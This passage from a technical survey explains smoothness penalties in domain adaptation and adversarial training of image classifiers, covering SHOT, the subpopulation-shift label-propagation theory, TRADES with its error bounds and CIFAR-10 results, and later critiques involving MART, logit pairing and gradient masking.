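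SHOT freezes the last layer, which turns features into classes, and adjusts the feature extractor so that predictions on target images become confident. Entropy minimisation again invites collapse. Where DIRT-T has the teacher term, SHOT has a diversity term. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over all target images, SHOT minimises

$$C_t(\theta) + \sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

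The second part is lowest when the network uses all classes equally often, which rules out a single answer for everything.

The diversity term accounts for most of the improvement on Office-Home, a dataset with pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. Averaged over its twelve tasks, accuracy was 60.2% without adaptation, 55.5% with entropy minimisation alone, and 70.5% with the diversity term added. Pseudo-labels based on the average features of each class raised it further to 71.8%. The diversity term assumes that the classes are about equally common in the target. If 90% of the images really were cats, it would push the network towards labelling many of them as something else.

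Of the two terms in DIRT-T's target loss, SHOT's objective includes only the entropy, not the smoothness penalty. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020) describes a later version, SHOT++, which returns to semi-supervised learning to transfer labels within the target domain.

### Which loss should be smooth?

VADA smooths the classifier and leaves the discriminator alone. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, asked which of the two losses benefits from smoothing, but they meant smoothness in the weights. Their method looks for weights at which the loss stays low under the worst small change to the weights themselves:

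$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\; \ell_s(\theta+\delta)$$

This is the inner maximisation of adversarial training applied to the weights instead of the image. It differs from the teacher term, which limits how far training actually moves the classifier.

On the Office-Home task from artistic images to clip art, domain adversarial training reached 54.3% accuracy. Smoothing the classification loss raised this to 55.7%, smoothing the discriminator's loss instead lowered it to 51.0%, and smoothing both gave 54.9%. The proposed explanation is that a smoothed discriminator separates the domains less well, so it underestimates their divergence and gives the feature extractor a poorer training signal. A smooth classification loss makes the adversarial training of the two networks more stable.

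Rangwani and colleagues also compared their method with virtual adversarial training on four Office-Home tasks, and reported improvements of 2.4 points for their method and 0.9 for virtual adversarial training. But they gave the baseline average as 59.2%, while the four baseline results average 59.8%, so the correct improvements are about 1.8 and 0.3 points. Smoothing over images therefore hardly helped on these tasks, where the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Smoothing over weights helped more with vision transformers, a newer kind of network. Over all twelve Office-Home tasks, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer and from 68.4% to 69.5% with a convolutional network.

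*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) repeats the analysis and again links stable training and better accuracy on the target domain to low curvature of the classification loss with respect to the weights.

### A theory that needs no good teacher on the target

The expansion theory in the previous section requires pseudo-labels that are mostly right, but in domain adaptation a source classifier may be mostly wrong on the target. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, found conditions under which label propagation works even if the source classifier is entirely wrong on the target.

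They divide each class into subpopulations. Among dogs, for example, the source might contain poodles eating dog food and the target Labradors eating meat. Each source subpopulation is paired with a target subpopulation of the same class, and the two together must satisfy expansion, so that any small part of the pair has neighbours in the rest of it. The teacher only has to be right on the source. In every source subpopulation, the correct class must lead every other class by a margin γ in the share of images that receive it. The new classifier agrees with the teacher on source images as often as possible, subject to changing its answer within a neighbourhood for at most a fraction μ of all images. If no subpopulation is more than $R$ times as common in the target as in the source, and small sets expand by a factor $c$, then

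$$\mathrm{err}_T \;\le\; \max\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\cdot\frac{8R\mu}{\gamma}$$

If $c = 2$, $R = 2$, μ = 0.1% and the teacher correctly labels 90% of each source subpopulation, the target error is at most 6%.

Suppose the new classifier gives most images in a pair one label and a minority another. By expansion, the minority has many neighbours outside itself that get a different label. Only a fraction μ of images may be near such a change, so the minorities must be small, and nearly every pair gets a single label throughout. The teacher's margin on the source half then determines which label it is. Labels therefore pass from source to target through the pair, and the error goes to zero with μ however many mistakes the teacher makes.

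The theory depends on source and target images being neighbours, but MNIST digits and house numbers are too far apart in pixel space for any small radius to work. Cai and colleagues therefore allow neighbourhoods to be defined in a space of learned features. Feature matching can then still help, by bringing paired source and target images close enough together for smoothness to connect them.

Their experiments used FixMatch, which relies on augmentation instead of adversarial perturbations. In the main test, source and target shared 30 broad classes, but each class contained different kinds of object in the two domains. All methods started from the same features, which a network had learned without labels. Accuracy on the target was 56.7% with source-only training, 61.0% with domain adversarial training, 64.0% with a stronger feature-matching method, and 72.6% with FixMatch. On Office-Home,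 where the domains differ mainly in style, they matched the features first and then trained with FixMatch, which raised average accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%.

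## Boundary error and TRADES

Virtual adversarial training and VADA use the smoothness penalty to classify ordinary images more accurately. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) used it to defend a classifier against attack. They arrived at the penalty by working out which errors an attacker can cause, and called their method TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

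### Natural error and boundary error

The theory is for two classes, −1 and +1. The network gives each image $x$ a single score $f(x)$, and its answer is the sign of the score, so the decision boundary is where $f(x) = 0$. The answer is correct when the score has the same sign as the label $y$, which makes $f(x)y$ positive. For a random image $X$ with label $Y$, the natural error, robust error and boundary error are

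$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0, \text{ but some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X')f(X) \le 0]$$

and they satisfy an exact equation:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$$

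An attacker always succeeds on an image that the network misclassifies, because the perturbation ball includes the image itself. The attacker succeeds on a correctly classified image only if the ball reaches the decision boundary. These two cases can't overlap, so the attacker's overall probability of success is the sum of their probabilities.

The same split works for any number of classes, so the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were clean and 45.8% under attack. Its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error 41.5%, so more than three quarters of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly before they were altered.

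### An example where accuracy and robustness conflict

Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example that the most accurate classifier can be the least robust. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into an even number of pieces of length ε that alternate between class −1 and class +1. The Bayes classifier, the most accurate possible on clean inputs, labels every piece correctly. But every input lies within ε of a point where the class changes, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer by moving the input at most ε. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer.

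| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 here. The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on how far the attacker can move a point. If that distance is a quarter of a piece, the Bayes classifier is vulnerable on about half of the inputs, and its robust error is about the same as the constant classifier's. If the distance is shorter, the Bayes classifier has both lower natural error and lower robust error. The example doesn't establish whether real images of different classes lie this close together.

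The paper's appendix shows that some boundary error can be unavoidable even without such a tight arrangement. The inputs there have many independent coordinates, each drawn from a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as a Gaussian. If a classifier assigns half of these inputs to each class, the share within ε of its boundary grows at least in proportion to ε. For Gaussian inputs, a straight boundary keeps this share lowest. The cluster assumption fails for such a distribution because it has no gap for the boundary to run through.

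### Replacing errors with losses

Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Finding the minimum by other means is NP-hard in general. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss $\phi(f(x)y)$ that is smooth or nearly so, such as the hinge loss, $\phi(z) = \max(1-z, 0)$, or the logistic loss, $\phi(z) = \log_2(1+e^{-z})$, which is the two-class cross-entropy in bits.

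Lowering a surrogate helps only if it also leads to fewer errors. Consider inputs that belong to class +1 with probability η. If the network gives them the score α, their average loss is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest average loss with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest overall. For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the lowest average loss is 0.4, at α = 1. A score of zero or below gives an average loss of at least 1, so choosing the less likely class raises the average loss by at least 0.6.

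This extra cost depends on how lopsided the classes are, which $\theta = 2\eta - 1$ measures. The ψ-transform, $\psi(\theta)$, is the largest convex function that never exceeds the extra cost. Let $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss of $f$ over all inputs, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach. A standard result from 2006 then gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)$$

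The hinge loss has $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so a surrogate loss within 0.02 of its minimum guarantees a natural error within 2 percentage points of its minimum. For the logistic loss, the same 0.02 guarantees only a natural error within about 17 points.

### The upper bound

The main result of Zhang and colleagues, their Theorem 3.1, bounds the robust error. For any classification-calibrated, non-negative loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, any classifier, any distribution and any $\lambda > 0$,

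$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Because robust error is natural error plus boundary error, the left side equals $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ plus $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$.
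2. Calibration bounds the excess natural error by $\psi^{-1}(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi)$.
3. The boundary error covers only correctly classified images near the boundary. Including the misclassified ones can only increase it, so it is at most the probability that some $X'$ in the ball gives $f(X')f(X) \le 0$. This condition no longer involves the label.
4. Dividing by λ does not change a sign, and $\phi(z)$ is at least 1 when $z$ is zero or negative. For every image near the boundary, the maximum of $\phi(f(X')f(X)/\lambda)$ over the ball is therefore at least 1. For all other images it is at least 0, so its average is at least the probability in step 3.

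(Strictly, step 4 needs slightly more than the stated assumptions, since a loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$ could still dip below 1 for negative arguments. All four losses listed in the paper decrease throughout, so they cause no problem.)

The last term of the bound is a smoothness penalty, and like the one in virtual adversarial training it needs no label. Its strength depends on λ. If λ is very large, $f(X')f(X)/\lambda$ is close to zero for any classifier, so the penalty hardly affects the choice, and on the interval example the best solution approaches the Bayes classifier. If λ is very small, the penalty for any boundary near the data becomes very large, and the best solution approaches the constant classifier.

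### What the matching lower bound means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that $\phi(z)$ tends to 0 as $z$ grows. For any gap between 0 and 1 on the left side, they construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the bound is exact up to an arbitrarily small amount. Nobody can therefore improve the bound for all distributions and classifiers at once, but it may still be far too high for a particular dataset and network.

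The construction is also rather special. It has only two possible inputs, and +1 is at least as likely as −1 at both, but the classifier always outputs −1. The classifier therefore has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all of its robust error is natural error. Choosing a small λ makes the penalty almost zero. The example proves that the term for natural error cannot be improved in general, but it does not show how closely the smoothness penalty tracks the boundary error.

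To gauge how tight the bound is, the group trained a network on MNIST to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, and estimated both sides of the inequality for four values of λ. The two sides differed by about 0.006 each time, which they call very small. But the robust error was also only about 0.006, so the bound, most of which came from the penalty, was about twice the robust error.

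A bound on the robust error also does not guarantee that training will minimise it. That guarantee requires a surrogate loss that is calibrated for errors under attack, and *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) found that calibration for ordinary errors is not enough. If an input belongs to either class with probability ½, the average of any convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which is on the decision boundary, where an attacker can always force a mistake. A score too far from zero for the attacker to flip would be wrong only half the time. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the negative result for convex losses to classes of functions that include neural networks, and to the worst case of such a loss within the ball, which is what PGD training minimises. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep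 Learning* (2025), TRADES is not calibrated for errors under attack either, because it approximates a divergence term.

### From the bound to an algorithm

For a network with any number of classes, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}\big(p(\cdot|x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(p(\cdot|x),\,p(\cdot|x')\big)\Big\}$$

where $p(\cdot|x)$ is the output distribution and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, although most later accounts write the penalty as a KL divergence. The factor $1/\lambda$ is the smoothness weight.

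This objective omits the theorem's $\psi^{-1}$, and Zhang and colleagues rely on λ to approximate its effect. It also divides the whole penalty by λ, whereas the theorem divides only the argument of φ. The proof covers two classes. For more than two, the group substituted a multi-class calibrated loss without proving a corresponding bound, and they call the resulting algorithm heuristic. The theorem therefore motivates the form of the objective but guarantees nothing about a ten-class CIFAR-10 network.

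On CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

1. For each image $x$ in a batch of 128, set $x'$ to $x$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
2. Take the gradient of the penalty with respect to $x'$, move every input by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and return $x'$ to the ball of radius 0.031. Do this ten times.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy between the clean output and the label, plus $1/\lambda$ times the penalty at $x'$.

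The noise moves the search off the clean image, where the gradient of the penalty is zero, as in virtual adversarial training. Noise of only about a thirtieth of the radius is enough, because a sign step has the same length however small the gradient is. Ten steps can move an input by up to 0.07, slightly more than the width of the ball, so a search that starts in the wrong direction can still cross to the other side. The search makes training slow, and Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

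### The difference from PGD training

PGD training compares the perturbed output with the label, while TRADES compares the clean output with the label and the perturbed output with the clean one. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, write both losses as KL divergences, which makes them easy to compare. Let $y$ stand for the distribution that gives the correct class a probability of 1, and β for the smoothness weight:

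$$\text{PGD training: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[y\,\|\,p(\cdot|x')\big]$$

$$\text{TRADES: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[y\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x')\big]$$

Suppose again that the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and that a perturbation changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. The loss in PGD training is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. In TRADES it is 0.36 for the clean picture plus 0.21β for the change in the predictions, or 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.61 at β = 6. PGD training has no setting like β, so the relative importance of clean accuracy is fixed.

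Wu and colleagues prove that with two classes and β = 1, the TRADES loss is never higher than the PGD loss if the perturbed image is harder to classify than the clean one. They infer that splitting the loss makes it easier to optimise, and that this is why TRADES can use a weight well above 1. Their method FAIT splits the loss again, comparing the clean image with an intermediate point of the search, and that point with the final one. A second method rewards uncertain outputs, which is the opposite of the entropy minimisation in VADA. Both new methods gave higher robust accuracy than TRADES under AutoAttack.

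### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues varied the smoothness weight when training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and tested the network with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. The table shows the results in percent, and the boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Smoothness weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
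| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

At higher weights, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Raising it from 4 to 5 added 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. This step reduced boundary error by 1.6 points, but a rise in natural error offset most of the reduction. Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped rising at weights above 9, while clean accuracy kept falling. The trade-off was much smaller on MNIST with a radius of 0.1, where raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and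 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

The main comparison used WRN-34-10, a much larger network with the same design as the one from Mądry's team. All the methods in the table were attacked with 20-step PGD. The noise penalty, an earlier method, compares the outputs for an image and a copy with random Gaussian noise, without searching for the worst perturbation.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
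|---|---|---|
| Noise penalty | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| PGD training | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

At a weight of 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training. At a weight of 6, its robust accuracy was more than nine points higher than that of PGD training, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The noise penalty gave almost no robustness, although smoothing in random directions had made Miyato's networks more accurate on ordinary images.

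The group also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. The task was to classify small photographs from 200 classes, and the five best entries from the attack track tried to fool each defence. Attackers could see only the predicted label, not scores or gradients. The ranking used the mean ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that caused an error, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.41%. A competition entry combines an objective with many other choices, so this result is weaker evidence about the penalty itself than the comparisons on a common network are.

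### Stronger attacks and fairer comparisons

Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the published CIFAR-10 TRADES model to 53.08%, from the 56.43% reported under 1,000-step PGD. The PGD-trained network from Mądry's team lost about as much and ended at 44.04%, so TRADES kept its nine-point lead. The best gradient-based attack lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.10%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it only to 59.43%. Gradients clearly helped the attacker, so this model does not seem to rely on gradient masking.

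However, much of TRADES's lead came from factors other than its objective. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained both methods under identical conditions. They used a slightly smaller network, kept the version of each with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, and tested it with a combination of attacks similar to AutoAttack. PGD training reached 50.80% robust accuracy and 84.85% clean accuracy, while TRADES reached 51.91% and 82.74%. When the training radius was 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, PGD training reached 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, making it about as robust as TRADES and slightly more accurate on clean images.

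Small training details can matter as much as the choice between the two objectives. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10 and changed only the weight decay, the penalty on the size of the weights, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by roughly one point, to about 54%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

TRADES nevertheless remains a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026) runs it on CIFAR-10 with the recommended weight of 6 and a ten-step search, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a line of later methods that also adjust the training objective. Attackers can also use the TRADES objective. In 2026 work on Fisher geometry, Wei and colleagues search for the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy with the label plus the KL divergence from the clean output. The divergence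 is meant to disrupt the whole output distribution, in case a perturbation raises the loss without changing the order of the classes.

### Images that the network already gets wrong

The boundary error concerns only correctly classified images, but the proof of the upper bound drops that condition, and so does the algorithm. If the network classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, TRADES trains it to give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The cross-entropy on the clean picture trains the network toward the correct label, but a penalty with a weight of 6 can easily outweigh it.

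In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much such images matter. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and picked out the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, changing how they treated one set at a time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced robustness drastically, but leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed hardly affected it. Adding a KL penalty like the one in TRADES to the loss on either set improved robustness, more so for the misclassified images.

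That is not what the boundary error would lead one to expect, and their method, MART, accordingly applies the penalty more to misclassified images, not less. It minimises

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\cdot|x'),\,y\big) + \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x')\big]$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class for the clean image. BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy, which adds a term that also penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. As in PGD training, the search looks for the $x'$ that raises the cross-entropy with the label. For the picture with 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the factor $1-p_y(x)$ is 0.3 if it really shows a cat and 0.8 if it shows a dog.

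Unlike TRADES, MART also compares the perturbed output with the label. On a correctly classified image, any perturbation that changes the predicted class also makes it wrong, so the comparison with the label already covers what the stability penalty would add. On a misclassified image, matching the label under attack may be too hard, and keeping the output stable is an easier goal. Because MART still trains the perturbed output toward the label, the penalty is less likely to reinforce the mistake.

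Wang and colleagues reported that MART raised robust accuracy on ResNet-18 from 50.25% with TRADES to 55.57% under 20-step PGD, with almost the same clean accuracy. In their checks for gradient masking, attacks using the network's own gradients did more damage than attacks transferred from another network, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. But when Gowal and colleagues tested both methods on a larger network under stronger attacks, robust accuracy was practically the same, 51.93% for MART and 51.91% for TRADES, and MART was about two points less accurate on clean images. They found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks. In an extreme case, a very large MART network trained with extra images scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

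### Logit pairing, a similar loss that failed

A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs. Unlike TRADES, it compares logits instead of probabilities, and it finds the perturbation by raising the cross-entropy with the label instead of maximising the penalty itself. Zhang and colleagues point to both differences, and add that logit pairing has no theoretical guarantee.

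Kannan's group had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, against attacks that try to make the network give a particular wrong answer. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They used ordinary PGD with more steps. Going from 20 steps to 100 in the original evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly, and they then ran up to 1,000. Around some images the loss surface was bumpier than for an undefended network, so PGD took more steps to find an adversarial example. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released.

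*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested a wider set of models, including two methods from the same proposal that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of different unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a network trained with logit squeezing appeared to have a robust accuracy of 70.6% under PGD with default settings. Using larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random restarts reduced this to 5.0%. The same approach reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing from 62.4% to 4.1%.

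Adversarial logit pairing did better in these tests. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, its robust accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. A penalty on the difference between two outputs can therefore provide some real robustness, but it can also just make adversarial examples harder for an attack to find.

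### Gradient masking in TRADES itself

Researchers stopped trusting logit pairing but went on using TRADES. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, checked whether it has the same weakness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has images like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, with a smoothness weight of 3. Two runs that differed only in the random seed gave these accuracies, in percent:

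| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

In the unstable run, an attack that uses no gradients lowered accuracy far more than PGD did, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. This run also has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, so anyone choosing between the two runs with the usual validation would pick it, even though it is half as robust as the other.

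Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Low smoothness weights, small batches, high learning rates and many classes made instability more common. The table gives the number of unstable runs on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Smoothness weight | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
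| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With batches of 128 and a weight of 3, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem. At a weight of 1 it did not help, and neither did reducing the learning rate during training. All three runs that reduced it during training were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable, also at a weight of 1. Li and colleagues conclude that plain TRADES should not be fully trusted as a baseline with more than two classes. That seems too strong for the usual setting of CIFAR-10 with a weight of 6, where none of their six runs failed, but it is a fair warning for datasets with more classes or for lower weights.

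The probable cause is that TRADES can lower its penalty either by making the network smooth or by making it so rugged that ten gradient steps no longer find a perturbation that changes the output. When a run became unstable, its accuracy on perturbed training images jumped, and in some epochs (passes through the training data) it was higher than on the clean ones. At the same time, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights spiked suddenly, while the gradient of the cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of overfitting is less likely in PGD training because it ties the perturbed output to the label.

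To detect the problem during training, they used a measure of whether the search has converged. If the search ends at $x^k$ and $\ell$ is the attacker's loss, the measure is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x'-x^k,\;\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

This is the largest further increase in loss within the ball, as estimated from the gradient at $x^k$. It is near zero when the search has converged and high when the loss surface is too rugged for the search to converge.

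Some unstable runs recovered by themselves. Clean training accuracy dipped, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights, and the convergence measure fell back to almost zero. To imitate this, the algorithm computes the measure on validation images after each epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It never selects the network from an epoch above the threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, compared with 20.1% for regular runs. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of regular runs.

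## How the three objectives differ: norm, radius, search and gradient

The table compares how virtual adversarial training, VADA and TRADES apply the smoothness penalty.

| | Virtual adversarial training | VADA and DIRT-T | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | KL | KL | Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in the code |
| Norm | ℓ2 | Unspecified | ℓ∞ |
| Radius on CIFAR-10 | 10, or 8 with augmentation (whitened images) | Unspecified | 0.031 (pixel values from 0 to 1) |
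| Inner search | One power iteration | As in virtual adversarial training | Ten gradient-sign steps |
| Output that the gradient moves | Perturbed only | Unspecified | Clean and perturbed |
| Images in the penalty | Labelled and unlabelled | Source and target (DIRT-T: target only) | Labelled |
| Smoothness weight | 1 | Source 0 or 1, target 0.01 or 0.1 | Usually 1 or 6 |
| Companion terms | Cross-entropy on labels, sometimes entropy | VADA: cross-entropy on source labels, discriminator, target entropy. DIRT-T: target entropy, teacher term | Cross-entropy on labels |

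Shu and colleagues adopt the penalty of Miyato and colleagues but don't give a norm or a radius in their equation or list of settings. PyTorch Adapt's *vat loss*, an independent implementation for both papers, defaults to an ℓ2 radius of 8 and one power iteration. VADA also doesn't always smooth the source domain, since the best weight for the source penalty was zero on three of the seven image tasks.

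### What the norm changes

The logistic classifier used earlier to illustrate virtual adversarial training has weights (3, 4) and gives the first class a probability of 0.8. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 its approximate penalty was 0.02. With a single score, the penalty depends only on how far a perturbation can move that score:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Big(\max_\delta w^\top\delta\Big)^2$$

Under the ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along the weight vector and moves the score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, both inputs can change by the full 0.1, which moves the score by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so the approximate penalty rises to ½ × 0.16 × 0.49, or about 0.039.

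The general rule uses the dual norm. If the ball limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation to ε, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} w^\top\delta = \epsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

Most of the increase from 0.02 to 0.039 comes from the size of the ball. The corner (0.1, 0.1) has ℓ2 length 0.141, and an ℓ2 ball of that radius would give a penalty of 0.04. The shape of the ball matters when classifiers spread their weights differently. At the same probability of 0.8, a classifier with weights (5, 0) has a penalty of 0.02 under both norms, while the one with weights (3, 4) has 0.02 under ℓ2 and 0.039 under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ penalty therefore favours classifiers that rely on few inputs, while an ℓ2 penalty does not. With 3,072 inputs of equal weight, the ℓ∞ penalty is 3,072 times the ℓ2 penalty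 at the same ε.

The norm also determines which search is practical. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst direction is an eigenvector, which power iteration can find. Over an ℓ∞ ball, the quadratic approximation is largest at a corner, and a ball in 3,072 dimensions has $2^{3072}$ corners. TRADES therefore uses gradient-sign steps, which tend towards a corner but may not reach the best one. The released TRADES code also has an ℓ2 option, so the method doesn't depend on ℓ∞.

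Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, tried to avoid the search by penalising the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the image. They state that this sum bounds the quadratic's maximum over a ball of radius 1 for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2. This is false for ℓ∞ in the logistic example, where the eigenvalues of $H$ add up to 4 but the maximum over the ball is 0.16 × 49 = 7.84. A network can therefore be considerably more sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack than one would infer from their penalty.

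### Why the radii are hard to compare

On a CIFAR-10 image, TRADES's ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.72. Miyato and colleagues' released code, *vat tf*, uses an ℓ2 radius of 10 for virtual adversarial training on the same dataset, or 8 with augmentation. These radii aren't directly comparable with the TRADES figure because the images were whitened, though they are numerically about five times as large.

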